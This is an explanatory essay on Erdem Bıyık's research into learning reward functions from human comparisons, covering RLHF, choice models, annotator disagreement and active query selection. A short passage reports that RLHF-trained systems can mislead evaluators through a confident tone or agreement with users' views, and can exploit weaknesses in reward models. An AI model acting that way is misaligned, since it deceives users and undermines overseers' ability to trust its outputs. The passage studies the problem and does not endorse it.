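# Erdem Bıyık on the limits of human feedback for aligning AI systems

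## Who Erdem Bıyık is and how AI systems learn goals from human choices

Erdem Bıyık is a robotics researcher at the University of Southern California (USC) who studies how machines can infer what people want from the feedback people give them. He earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford in 2022 under the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh, then spent a year at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, working with Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan. He joined USC in August 2023 and heads the Learning and Interactive Robot Autonomy Lab, or Lira Lab. Chatbot companies also use this family of methods, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to turn a model that only continues text into one whose answers people rate highly.

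Bıyık states his position most briefly in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, an article based on a talk at the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He proposes to model the human as a "fallible but informative teacher" and the robot as an active learner. People make mistakes and want different things, so a system should not take any single answer at face value. But each answer is still evidence, and the engineering problem is to learn more from it. Bıyık works on this by having the system choose the questions likely to be most informative, and by accepting richer feedback than a simple choice, such as a spoken correction or stopping the robot by hand.

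### Why engineers learn reward functions instead of writing them

A reward function assigns each behaviour a number for how good it is. Bıyık's Stanford thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), uses the example of a robot reaching for an object on a desk. The robot gets positive reward for getting close to the object and negative reward for hitting something on the way. Roboticists call one recorded run of behaviour a trajectory, and its score is the sum of its rewards. Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores as high as possible.

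Anyone who writes a robot's rule by hand has to settle every trade-off in advance, such as how many extra seconds a centimetre of clearance from a glass of water is worth. The robot will then optimise the rule as written, whatever its author meant. Bıyık calls writing such rules "extremely challenging" for complex tasks. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) make a similar case in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey concerned mostly with language models. They argue that learning from people's judgments spares people from specifying the goal by hand and can reduce the risk that a system finds a loophole in a crude hand-written rule.

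Roboticists first tried to learn the reward function from demonstrations, in which a person performs the task, often by steering the robot. This approach, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the demonstrations are close to optimal. Bıyık's thesis starts from the observation that they rarely are, partly because a robot arm with many joints is hard to steer. A comparison is easier to give, because the person only watches two trajectories and says which is better. In *Learning from Human Feedback*, a lecture for a USC course on robot learning, Bıyık illustrates this by asking the class how dark a patch of blue is, and then which of two blues is darker. The second question is much easier to answer reliably.

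### From a choice to a belief

To learn from comparisons, the system first needs a compact description of each trajectory, made up of features. The features in Bıyık's lecture include the robot's final distance to a notebook, its minimum distance to an obstacle and its average speed. The reward function combines these features using unknown parameters, written *w*, which the system has to learn. In the simplest version, which Bıyık used for most of the thesis experiments, the reward is a weighted sum of the features, so *w* lists how much the person cares about each one.

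The system keeps a belief about *w*, meaning a probability for every candidate value. It begins with a prior, P(*w*), which may be flat or may come from a few demonstrations. Then it repeats three steps. It shows the person a query (a pair of trajectories), records the choice, and updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

P(*w* | data) ∝ P(*w*) × ∏ P(answer | *w*, query)

The symbol ∏ means a product over all the queries so far, and ∝ means "proportional to," so the system rescales the results to sum to one after multiplying. For each candidate *w*, the system calculates how likely a person with those values would have been to give the answers this person gave. It then raises the probability of candidates that make those answers likely and lowers the probability of the others.

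Multiplying the terms in this way requires the assumption, stated in Bıyık's thesis, that each answer depends only on the current query and on *w*. The model does not fit a person who changes their mind halfway through or who judges each pair against the previous one.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The update is only as good as the term P(answer | *w*, query), which is a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two options under a given *w*, then

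P(person chooses A) = exp(β·R(A)) / [exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))]

Dividing through by the numerator gives 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[R(A) − R(B)])), so only the difference between the rewards matters. The parameter β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. The thesis calls it the "rationality coefficient", and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) calls it the "rationality parameter". If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the person chooses A 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1, and 95% at β = 3. As β grows without limit, the randomness disappears and every answer becomes a strict constraint on *w*.

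A small example shows how β affects the belief. A robot carries coffee past a laptop, and there are only two candidates for *w*: the person cares about clearance, or the person cares about speed. Each starts at 50%. Trajectory A swings wide and trajectory B cuts close. A scores 1 higher than B if the person cares about clearance, and 1 lower if the person cares about speed. The person picks A. With β = 1, the probability of "clearance" rises to 73%, then to 88% after a second such answer and 95% after a third. With β = 3, it reaches 95% after the first answer. If a designer sets β too high, one careless answer can therefore make the system nearly certain of the wrong goal.

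It is also easy to forget that β and the scale of the rewards are tangled together. A difference of 1 at β = 3 predicts exactly the same choices as a difference of 3 at β = 1, so comparisons alone cannot separate a careful person from a person with strong preferences. (Bıyık leaves β out of the formula altogether in the AAAI article.)

The formula's more important limitation is that it attributes every choice of the worse option to chance. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the standard reading of Bradley-Terry learning as estimating hidden utilities from noisy comparisons. If someone always misjudges distances in the same direction, or a second person wants something else, the formula treats the resulting choices as random noise. The main alternative in Bıyık's lecture, the Thurstonian model, has the same limitation. It adds bell-curve noise to each reward and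 predicts that the person picks the option with the higher total, so errors are still random.

Bıyık knows the model is wrong in places. In the AAAI article he mentions work with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics that includes systematic biases. In the lecture he presents the axiom behind this family of models, from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, which says that adding an option to a menu does not change the relative odds of the options already there. He then gives counterexamples "for fun". One is the compromise effect at Starbucks, where adding a larger cup can shift people's choices among the smaller ones. His next slide has the heading "Regardless…", and he continues with the axiom. This seems to reflect the field's attitude, which is to use the model because it is tractable.

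### How RLHF differs from the Bayesian method

In the AAAI article, Bıyık treats RLHF as the more recent name for preference-based learning. He is more exact in the lecture, where he lists "two major changes" that turn the Bayesian method into RLHF.

The first is that RLHF replaces the belief with a loss function, which measures how badly the current reward model (a learned estimate of the reward function behind the feedback) fits people's answers. Training adjusts the model's parameters in gradient steps that lower the loss. For comparisons, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that Bradley-Terry gives to the choice the person made. If the model rates A above B by 1, with β = 1, then an answer of A gives a loss of 0.31 and an answer of B gives a loss of 1.31, and the surprising answer changes the parameters more. RLHF therefore keeps the choice model and its assumption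 about noise, but it loses the uncertainty about the reward function. Bıyık points out in the thesis that gradient training yields only a point estimate, a single best guess at the reward function, while the Bayesian method yields a distribution.

Engineers accept that loss because keeping a belief over every parameter of a neural network quickly becomes infeasible, though it is easy for a handful of weights. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) try to recover the uncertainty by keeping a belief over only 200 directions in the network's parameter space. They update it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The filter uses only the newest answer, so the method doesn't require retraining on old ones. Across 12 simulated control tasks, it ran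 about five times faster than an ensemble, the common workaround in which several separately trained models stand in for a distribution. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and a computer produced most of the "human" answers by sampling from the Bradley-Terry formula. Zhou and Biyik leave open whether the method would work for reward models as large as those behind chatbots.

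The second change concerns where the options come from. The Bayesian update doesn't generate trajectories, so they have to come from elsewhere. In RLHF, they come from a policy, the part of the system that decides what to do. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model. After fitting the reward model, the developers train the policy to score well on it, the improved policy produces new options, and people compare those. Bıyık's two examples are the 2017 work of Paul Christiano and colleagues, which popularised the procedure, and InstructGPT, the language model that OpenAI described in 2022.

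Casper and colleagues set out the version for language models. Developers start with a model pretrained on text, then:

1. They sample outputs and collect feedback, which the formalism represents as *y* = *f*(H, *x*, ε): a function of the human H, the example *x* and random noise ε.
2. They fit a reward model by minimising a loss over all the feedback.
3. They adjust the language model to maximise its expected reward, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Without that penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense.

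In principle these steps form a loop, but developers of language models often run them one after another. H also represents one person with one reward function. Casper and colleagues say this misdescribes the process, and in an appendix they offer a replacement with many people whose behaviour depends on context.

### What Bıyık has said, and with whom

Most of what Bıyık has published in his own name is about robots. His 2022 thesis is the best source for the foundations of his view, although much of it reworks papers written with colleagues. The AAAI article, which he wrote alone, is the most direct statement of his current programme. He summarises the problem in a one-page abstract of the same talk, in *Efficient Robot Learning via Interaction with Humans*: demonstrations are unreliable and need a lot of data, while comparisons avoid most of those problems but still need a lot of data.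 His undated lecture slides, which cite work from 2024, show what he teaches but are weaker evidence of how strongly he holds these views. He wrote the September 2026 paper with its first author, Yutai Zhou, a doctoral student in the Lira Lab, so its claims belong to both of them.

The 2023 survey contains the broadest claims about language models, but Bıyık is 28th of its 32 authors. Stephen Casper of MIT and Xander Davies of Harvard share first authorship. Being a co-author suggests that Bıyık generally agrees with the survey, but it is poor evidence for his view on any particular claim. His curriculum vitae also lists a 2023 talk he gave in Amsterdam on open problems in RLHF "and Potential Solutions for Data-Efficiency". The second half of that title is much closer to his own research than most of the survey is.

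### Tractable and fundamental problems

Casper and colleagues divide the problems with RLHF into tractable ones, which developers could reasonably address within RLHF by using better methods, and fundamental ones, which they could overcome only with a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. Better RLHF may ease a fundamental problem, but developers must either avoid the rest of it by not using RLHF or compensate with other safety measures. (One sentence in the survey describes fundamental problems as ones that "could be fully addressed with RLHF". It is almost certainly missing a "not", since it contradicts the discussion section.) The survey lists 13 tractable problems and 10 fundamental ones.

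The authors rightly call the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems "soft". They class careless mistakes by evaluators as tractable while granting that nobody can eliminate them. They class the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback as fundamental because it is unavoidable in practice, but a developer who replaced RLHF with another method that relies on human data would face the same trade-off. They also concede that the impossibility of representing a diverse society with one reward function is a limitation of AI alignment in general. So "fundamental" is best read as a judgment that better technique will not be enough, not as proof that RLHF in particular causes the problem.

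Bıyık's own research addresses two of the ten fundamental problems: the trade-off between cost and quality, and the trade-off between how much a piece of feedback conveys and how much effort it takes to give. If these problems are correctly classified as fundamental, choosing better questions and accepting richer answers can ease both trade-offs but cannot remove them.

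## Mistakes and disagreement in human feedback

The Bradley-Terry model treats bias and disagreement as random noise. This is hard to correct because a careless mistake, a consistent bias and a difference in taste can all produce the same answers.

### Why demonstrations mislead

In the USC lecture, Bıyık gives three reasons a robot that learns from demonstrations can learn the wrong goal: robots with many joints are hard to steer, people don't like their own demonstrations, and people act suboptimally in risky situations.

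The steering problem is mostly mechanical. The learner may mistake clumsy movements for preferences, but better controls would help. The second problem, which better controls would not fix, is that people may not want a car to drive as they do. Bıyık's thesis cites a 2017 study by Chandrayee Basu and colleagues, which suggests that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. If so, a car trained on even a perfect recording of its owner's driving would learn a style the owner would dislike.

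The evidence on risk comes from Bıyık's own work with colleagues at Stanford. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020), they asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost them $500, while stopping would make them late and bring a different fine. The chance of the light turning red was either 5% or 95%. The experimenters also varied how much they told people about that chance, and whether people had eight seconds to answer or as long as they liked.

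Most people stopped in every condition, which was the better choice at 95% but the worse one at 5%. When one option was far better than the other, participants picked it in 93% of trials, so they had not simply misunderstood the task.

In a second experiment, fifty people online chose which of two cup towers to build with a robot arm. The stable tower was certain to earn 20 points. The unstable one would earn 105 points if it stood, but it fell four times in five, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most people chose the stable tower. Ten people who worked with the real robot chose it in 75% of trials.

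"Suboptimal" is a strong word for giving up one expected point to get a sure 20, which an economist might call risk aversion. The Bradley-Terry model fails under either description, because adding noise can never make the option with the lower expected reward the majority's choice. If the rewards are 20 and 21, the formula gives the stable tower a probability of at most 50%, which it reaches only at β = 0.

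### Modelling a bias instead of noise

Kwon and colleagues replaced expected reward with cumulative prospect theory, in which people perceive both rewards and probabilities through a distorting lens. The perceived value of a reward R is

v(R) = R^a for gains, and v(R) = −λ(−R)^b for losses

When *a* and *b* are between 0 and 1, the difference between 100 and 110 feels smaller than the difference between 0 and 10. If λ is above 1, losses weigh more than equal gains. A second function inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. The model then puts the distorted values through the same exponential formula, so it keeps the random noise and adds a systematic bias.

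Take *a* = 0.5 for illustration, and leave the probabilities undistorted. The stable tower is now worth √20 ≈ 4.5, and the unstable one is worth 0.2 × √105 ≈ 2.0. The model predicts that most people will build the stable tower, which they did. (Inflating the 20% chance of success would pull the other way, so the curve in the rewards has to do the work here.)

The experimenters scored each model by the logarithm of a standard distance between its predicted distribution of choices and the real one, so lower is better. In the driving study, prospect theory scored −5.7 and the noise-only model −3.3. The whole advantage came from the 5% condition, where people chose badly. In the online cup study the scores were −8.7 and −1.3, but these somewhat overstate prospect theory's advantage, because the experimenters fitted both models to the same choices they scored them on, and prospect theory has more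 parameters. The test with the real robot is more convincing. When the robot used prospect theory to predict which cup its partner would take, the pair finished sooner and the robot travelled a shorter distance.

A bigger obstacle to using this for reward learning is that the robot in these experiments was given the rewards and probabilities, and only had to predict the person's choice. A robot learning the reward function wouldn't have that information. If it sees someone build the stable tower, it can't tell from that one choice whether the person is averse to risk or just likes stable towers. As Casper and colleagues note, modelling human irrationality can itself make reward learning difficult. The experiments are good evidence that the bias exists, but much weaker evidence that a robot could correct for it.

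Bıyık uses comparisons alone or on top of demonstrations. They avoid the steering problem, and they probably help with the second problem too, since people judge the driving from outside. The bias about risk appeared even when people chose between two options, accelerating or stopping, so comparisons remove it only if people compare finished runs, where nothing is uncertain any more.

### The people who judge language models

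Annotators who compare chatbot answers get tired and bored. Companies often pay them per example, which rewards haste, and some annotators have a chatbot do the work. In their survey, Casper and colleagues class such careless mistakes as tractable. That seems right if the mistakes are independent, because more labels will average them out. But they also warn that many annotators can make the same mistake. For example, when developers ask for text that satisfies certain constraints, annotators may come to prefer evasive answers with little content, and collecting more such labels only makes the reward model more confident.

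The survey also classifies missing information as a tractable problem. In one experiment, people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of towards the object, because the judges could not tell the difference. A second camera angle would presumably have helped.

However, the survey classes the problem as fundamental when tasks are too hard for people to judge. Its best example is a 2022 study by William Saunders and colleagues, in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries of passages. Another 2022 study found that people missed security holes that AI coding assistants had introduced.

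Oversights like these can reverse what a reward model learns. In an example from the survey, evaluators always recognise that actions of type A are worth 1. They rate type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its value and rate it 0 in the other 60%. A therefore wins 60% of the comparisons, although B's ratings average 4.

The other fundamental problem is that an AI system can mislead its evaluators. The reward model learns what people approve of, which is not always what is good for them, and training then pushes the language model towards what earns approval. A confident tone or agreement with the user's opinions may earn approval more easily than a correct answer. This is worse than a task simply being hard to evaluate, because optimisation searches for outputs whose flaws evaluators will miss.

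Most of the studies behind these claims date from 2022 and 2023 and tested models much weaker than today's. They probably understate the difficulty for unaided evaluators, since the work to be checked has become harder. The argument that evaluators are careless depends less on how capable the models are. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still describe human feedback as inherently noisy and subjective, and warn that a policy may exploit weaknesses in its reward model instead of improving. However, they are statisticians restating the problem, and they do not provide a new measurement of how often evaluators are wrong.

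### When people disagree

Now suppose nobody makes a mistake, but 60% of a large group of annotators prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. A single Bradley-Terry reward model with β = 1 fits these choices best when it predicts a 60% probability that A is preferred. The odds are then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so A's reward is ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41 higher than B's.

By that number, A is slightly better, which may not be true for anyone in the group. The 40% think A is worse, and the 60% may think it is much better. The same gap would come from people who all have the same mild preference for A but choose noisily, or from the evaluators in the survey's example who overlooked B's value. When developers train a language model on this reward, they push it towards A for everyone, and the minority's view only makes the gap smaller.

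The survey's figures on agreement have the same ambiguity. Casper and colleagues collected rates of agreement among annotators, and between annotators and researchers, from three language-model projects published between 2020 and 2022. The rates ranged from 63% to 77%. These figures are now historical, but they show how much disagreement there was in early RLHF, since two people flipping coins would agree half the time.

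If each annotator picks the better of two answers with probability *p*, and errors are independent, two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 63% then implies *p* ≈ 0.75, and 77% implies *p* ≈ 0.87, so annotators may have been wrong on about 13% to 25% of the questions. The agreement rates would be the same if nobody was ever wrong and 75% or 87% of people held the majority view on each question. Presumably both mistakes and real disagreement contribute, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show how much.

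The survey cites an early paper by Bıyık as evidence of real differences in taste. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, asked ten people to answer 150 queries about simulated driving and ball tossing, and learned a separate reward function for each person. In driving, eight people wanted nearly the same thing. Of the other two, one preferred hitting another car to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses and accepted them to keep up speed.

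People disagreed more about ball tossing. Three of the ten preferred the nearer of two baskets, while others preferred the farther one. Some who preferred the farther basket would rather see the ball fly far past than land in the nearer one, because overshooting at least counted as an attempt.

The survey describes these results as "distinct clusters", which overstates the differences a little. Bıyık and Sadigh say the driving preferences were very close, and in ball tossing, one of their four groups differed from another mainly in how unsure its members were. The baskets are still a clear example, because no average of "near" and "far" describes what those ten people wanted.

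### Recovering several reward functions from rankings

An obvious fix is to learn several reward functions, along with the share of answers that comes from each. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) call this a multimodal reward in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*. Their running example is a robot that must put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but full, the top one holds cooked meals, and the bottom one has space but usually holds toys.

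Myers and colleagues assume that the system doesn't know who gave each answer. If it did, it could fit a separate model for each person. But they point out that splitting the data this way would keep the system from using one person's answers to learn about similar people, and that one person may have several modes. For example, a timid driver may become aggressive when late.

Anonymous comparisons of two options may not contain enough information, however many the system collects. Suppose half of a population ranks the shelves top, middle, bottom, and the other half ranks them bottom, middle, top. Every pairwise question then splits 50–50. The same happens in a second population where half rank them middle, bottom, top and half rank them top, bottom, middle. No number of anonymous comparisons can distinguish these populations from each other, or either one from people answering by coin flip.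 But nobody in the first population puts the middle shelf first, and half of the second does. A full ranking reveals the difference because it records several choices by the same person together.

The method models a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks a favourite from all the options using the exponential formula, then picks a favourite from the rest, and so on. (This relies on Luce's axiom again, Starbucks cups and all.) The probability of a ranking is the average of its probabilities under the different reward functions, weighted by their shares. Building on a theorem by Zhibing Zhao and colleagues, Myers and colleagues prove that rankings of K trajectories are generally enough to identify M reward functions if

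M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ! is the factorial. Rankings of six cover two reward functions, and rankings of eight cover six.

In a simulation, 100 pairs of artificial people had different goals for a lunar lander, and each pair answered 15 queries with six trajectories in each. As answers came in, a model with two reward functions became more accurate, while the typical error of a model with one reward function stayed roughly constant.

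They also tested the method on people. Twenty-four participants ranked lander trajectories under one of two hidden instructions, to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. Another 26 worked in pairs and used their own preferences to rank videos of a real robot shelving the banana. These studies mainly compared ways of choosing queries, so they support the mixture model less directly than the simulation does.

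The designer also has to choose the number of reward functions, M, in advance, although fitting several values of M might reveal the right one. Ranking eight trajectories is demanding, and ranking eight long chatbot answers would be harder still.

### Varied preferences in language models

One of two lines of work on chatbots from 2026 keeps a single reward function but tries to make it a fair average of people's preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a choice does not show how much the person cares. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 1 point, the other 40% prefer B by 3, and everyone answers consistently. B is better on average by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points, but a reward model trained on choices alone ranks A first.

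They quote a 2025 result by Paul Gölz and colleagues on how bad this can get. In the worst case, the best option's average utility exceeds that of the option learned from choices by a factor of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is 1.08 at β = 1 and 5 at β = 10. The loss grows as people become more consistent. A perfectly consistent person picks A every time, whether they prefer it slightly or strongly, so some noise is useful because it shows how strong the preference is.

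Echenique and colleagues' remedy is to record how long each answer takes. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options and answers when the evidence reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when the preference is stronger. They use the response times to weight the choices, and prove that the resulting estimate converges on the population's average preference even if each person is anonymous and answers only once.

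On real data from 98 people choosing between money now and more money later, the estimate's direction matched the average of the individual preferences with a similarity of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect. The method that used only choices levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994. The gain was consistent but small. The data also did not involve language models, whose standard preference datasets do not record response times.

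The method also assumes that everyone has the same threshold, meaning that everyone is equally cautious. A bored annotator who clicks at once would look like someone with a strong preference, so careless mistakes would do more damage than before. Even if the method works perfectly, it recovers the average preference. The minority's preferences get their proper weight in that average, but the minority still gets the same chatbot as everyone else.

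Personalisation means giving up a single reward function for all users. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to infer a user's tastes from a few earlier choices, supplied with each new question. If a user has preferred a quiet birthday dinner to a big party, the model might suggest photography as a new hobby. In one version, the model first writes a short description of the user, then uses it to answer. Because real data of this kind is scarce, they generated more than a million preferences from artificial users.

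The personalised model's answers beat those of a model without personalisation 87% of the time with artificial users and 70% with real people, where 50% would mean no improvement. The drop suggests that the artificial users were easier to please than real ones, or at least more coherent. But 70% is a substantial result for a method that uses only a handful of choices. Singh and colleagues deliberately studied everyday questions rather than the controversial ones used in earlier work on personalisation.

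All three methods start from the claim that one reward function cannot represent a diverse society. But they weaken the survey's case for calling this problem fundamental, at least for matters of taste. Learning a mixture of rewards, or a reward for each user, is still learning from human feedback, and it lets two people get different answers about hobbies. It helps much less when people have to share one outcome, such as where a household puts its one banana or which requests a company's chatbot refuses for everybody. Better estimates of what each person wants would inform such decisions, but someone still has to choose how to weigh those preferences.

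## How the choice of question affects the answer and its cost

The same person can answer one question well and another badly, even when both are about the same thing, as with Bıyık's two questions about shades of blue. The options matter as well as the wording. The exponential formula always obeys Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing A over B depend only on their two rewards, so a third option cannot change them. Suppose a café sells Short, Tall and Grande cups, and out of 100 customers 50 pick Tall and 30 pick Grande. If the café adds a Venti, it can take customers from every size under the formula, but Tall must still outsell Grande five to three. The compromise effect in Bıyık's lecture breaks this rule. Grande gains on Tall because it is now a middle size, and no fixed set of rewards for the four cups fits both menus. Comparing only two options avoids the most direct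 form of the problem, but it can return when people rank six trajectories at once.

The effect of the instructions given to annotators is less clear. In their 2023 survey, Casper and colleagues remarked that nobody had publicly studied it. The papers on language models discussed below, from 2024 to 2026, change which pairs annotators judge but not the instructions. Bıyık's own work also concerns the choice of options more than the wording of the question.

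### Why comparisons are expensive

The answer to a question with two options can convey at most one bit of information. Suppose a designer wants to estimate the ten weights of a reward function, each to one of 100 levels. Identifying one of the 100¹⁰ candidates takes about 66 bits, so the designer needs at least 67 comparisons, even if the person answering never makes a mistake and every question splits the remaining candidates exactly in half.

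Random questions do much worse because the system can often already predict the answer. Neural networks have far more than ten weights, and Zhou and Bıyık warn that learning a reward model this way can take thousands of comparisons, which is often impractical. Active learning tries to reduce that number by letting the system pick the questions.

### How volume removal goes wrong

An obvious strategy is to ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict. Volume removal, which Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues applied to reward learning in 2017, is a version of this. Each Bayesian update shrinks the total weight of the candidates before the system rescales it to one. Volume removal picks the pair with the largest expected shrinkage, which works out as

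1 − P(A)² − P(B)²

where P(A) is the system's overall probability that the person will pick A, averaged over its belief about *w*. The highest possible score is 0.5, when P(A) is 50%.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that showing the person the same trajectory twice maximizes this objective. Every candidate then gives each answer a probability of 50%, so either answer halves every candidate's weight, which earns the top score. But rescaling the weights to sum to one restores the original belief, so the system learns nothing. Volume removal had worked in practice because the search usually got stuck on some other pair before it found this one.

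Pairs that are merely similar are also a problem. In the paper's example, a robot that clears plates is learning how fast a person wants it to move, and starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. It asks whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. Either answer would rule out half of the possible speeds, but nobody can see the difference between the two.

### Information gain

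Bıyık and colleagues instead score a question by how much its answer should reduce uncertainty about *w*. They measure uncertainty by entropy, written H, which is the average surprise of an outcome. An outcome with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits. Bıyık's lecture gives the example of a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. Heads has a surprise of 0.074 bits and tails has a surprise of 4.322 bits, so the coin's entropy is 0.286 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit.

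The information gain of a question is the entropy of the belief before the answer, minus its expected entropy afterwards:

information gain = H(*w*) − E[H(*w* | answer)]

This is awkward to calculate when *w* has many parts. But the joint uncertainty about *w* and the answer is the same whichever of the two comes first:

H(*w*) + E[H(answer | *w*)] = H(answer) + E[H(*w* | answer)]

Rearranging gives

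information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | *w*)]

The first term is the system's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the person's preferences were known, and it is large when the person finds the options hard to tell apart. The best question is therefore one whose answer the system can't predict but the person can give confidently.

The table compares four pairs of routes for the coffee robot, assuming the person is equally likely to care about "clearance" or "speed".

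| Pair of routes | P(A) under "clearance" | P(A) under "speed" | Volume-removal score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost identical | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Somewhat different | 73% | 27% | 0.50 | 0.16 bits |
| Very different | 95% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.71 bits |
| A better on both counts | 95% | 95% | 0.10 | 0 bits |

In the first three rows, the system predicts that the person is equally likely to pick either route, so H(answer) is 1 bit and volume removal rates the pairs equally. In the first row, the person is equally likely to pick either route whatever their goal, so the answer provides 1 − 1 = 0 bits of information about that goal. In the third, the person has a 95% chance of answering in line with their goal, so the answer provides 1 − 0.286 ≈ 0.71 bits. The question in the last row is easy, but almost everyone picks A whatever their goal, so the answer doesn't help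 identify which goal the person has.

Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so the system picks one question at a time. Bıyık and colleagues show that a sequence chosen this way yields at least 95% as much information as the best sequence if it is three times as long.

A more serious limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the calculation depends on the model of how people choose. A question counts as easy when the Bradley-Terry model predicts a confident answer, but two long chatbot answers might differ greatly in reward and still be exhausting to compare.

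### Testing easy questions

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the two methods on four simulated tasks, including driving, tossing objects into baskets and reaching around obstacles. They created 100 artificial people with random weights and let each method choose from 500,000 random pairs. In all four tasks, information gain recovered the weights faster than volume removal and led to far fewer wrong answers. It led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did.

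They then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. Volume removal produced several pairs they could not tell apart. In the two simulations, participants also watched behaviour optimised for each learned reward function, and preferred the behaviour learned through information gain.

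The participants began by ranking the robot's features, described in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. This was sensible for comparing two algorithms, but it may have made their answers more consistent than those of someone who had never thought about what they wanted from a tossing robot. The study did not measure how such instructions affect answers.

In the AAAI article, Bıyık says that information gain improved data-efficiency tenfold over the baselines of the time, such as volume removal. The 2019 paper gives no single figure for the improvement. Volume removal sometimes shows people the same thing twice, so a tenfold gain over it doesn't imply a tenfold gain over random questions.

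### "About equal" and knowing when to stop

A person who sees no difference between two trajectories has to guess if the only answers are A and B. Bıyık and colleagues therefore added an "about equal" answer, with a parameter δ for the smallest difference a person notices. The probability of choosing A becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − [R(A) − R(B)]))

and likewise for B, with "about equal" taking the rest. At δ = 1, the value in their simulations, a person facing two equally good options says "about equal" 46% of the time. If A is better by 1, the person picks A 50% of the time, "about equal" 38% and B 12%. The odds of A against B are then about 4.2 to 1, up from 2.7 to 1 without the third answer. This breaks Luce's axiom, and reasonably so, since doubtful people no longer have to guess.

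In simulation, allowing the extra answer "about equal" reduced mistakes and sped up learning. To test whether it helped only by preventing guesses, the researchers repeated the experiment and discarded the "about equal" answers. Learning got worse in three of the four tasks, so those answers were themselves informative. (A third possible answer raises the most information one answer can carry from 1 bit to about 1.58 bits.) Participants in the user study could answer only A or B, so the paper's evidence for "about equal" comes entirely from simulated users.

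The same framework provides a stopping rule. The designer gives each question a cost, such as the time it takes to answer, and the system subtracts that cost from the question's information gain. It stops asking when every remaining question scores below zero. This rule is optimal because information has diminishing returns, so if the best next question isn't worth its cost, a longer series of questions won't be either. In simulations, the rule stopped close to the best point.

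Choosing the costs is difficult because someone has to decide how many seconds of a person's time one bit of information is worth. The researchers tuned this rate on 100 artificial users. They also tried a cost that favoured pairs differing mainly in one feature, because they expected people to find such pairs easier to interpret.

### Asking several questions at once

Choosing each question only after the previous answer is slow, because the person has to wait while the system updates its belief and searches for a new pair. Batch active learning picks several questions at once. Taking the ten highest-scoring pairs is a poor way to choose them, since they may be ten versions of the same question.

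Bıyık's solution uses determinantal point processes, probability distributions that favour varied sets. The probability of a set is proportional to the determinant of a matrix of similarities between its members. For two equally informative questions with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*². It is 0.99 when *s* = 0.1 and 0.19 when *s* = 0.9, so the system rarely picks near-duplicates. In the AAAI article, Bıyık reports that the system learned quickly from such batches in several robot simulations and spent much less time generating questions.

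### When the reward model is a neural network

Information gain requires a belief about the reward function. Zhou and Biyik's Kalman-filter method, PreferenceEKF, maintains such a belief for a neural network. In the main experiments, each learner started with eight labelled pairs and then chose 60 more from a pool of 150,000. The artificial annotators gave the wrong answer about 5–15% of the time. Zhou and Biyik scored each learner throughout training on how well it predicted answers to 3,000 unseen questions.

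PreferenceEKF clearly beat three of the four alternatives, including the ensemble. It roughly tied with the fourth, which samples many versions of the network's last layer, but took about 12 minutes instead of 13 hours.

However, choosing the questions contributed little to this success. PreferenceEKF scored only 0.01 higher with chosen questions than with random ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.077). The ensemble gained 0.12 from choosing its questions but still scored 0.05 lower than PreferenceEKF with chosen questions, so PreferenceEKF with random questions beat the ensemble with chosen ones by about 0.04. In this experiment, the method of learning from the answers mattered more than the choice of questions.

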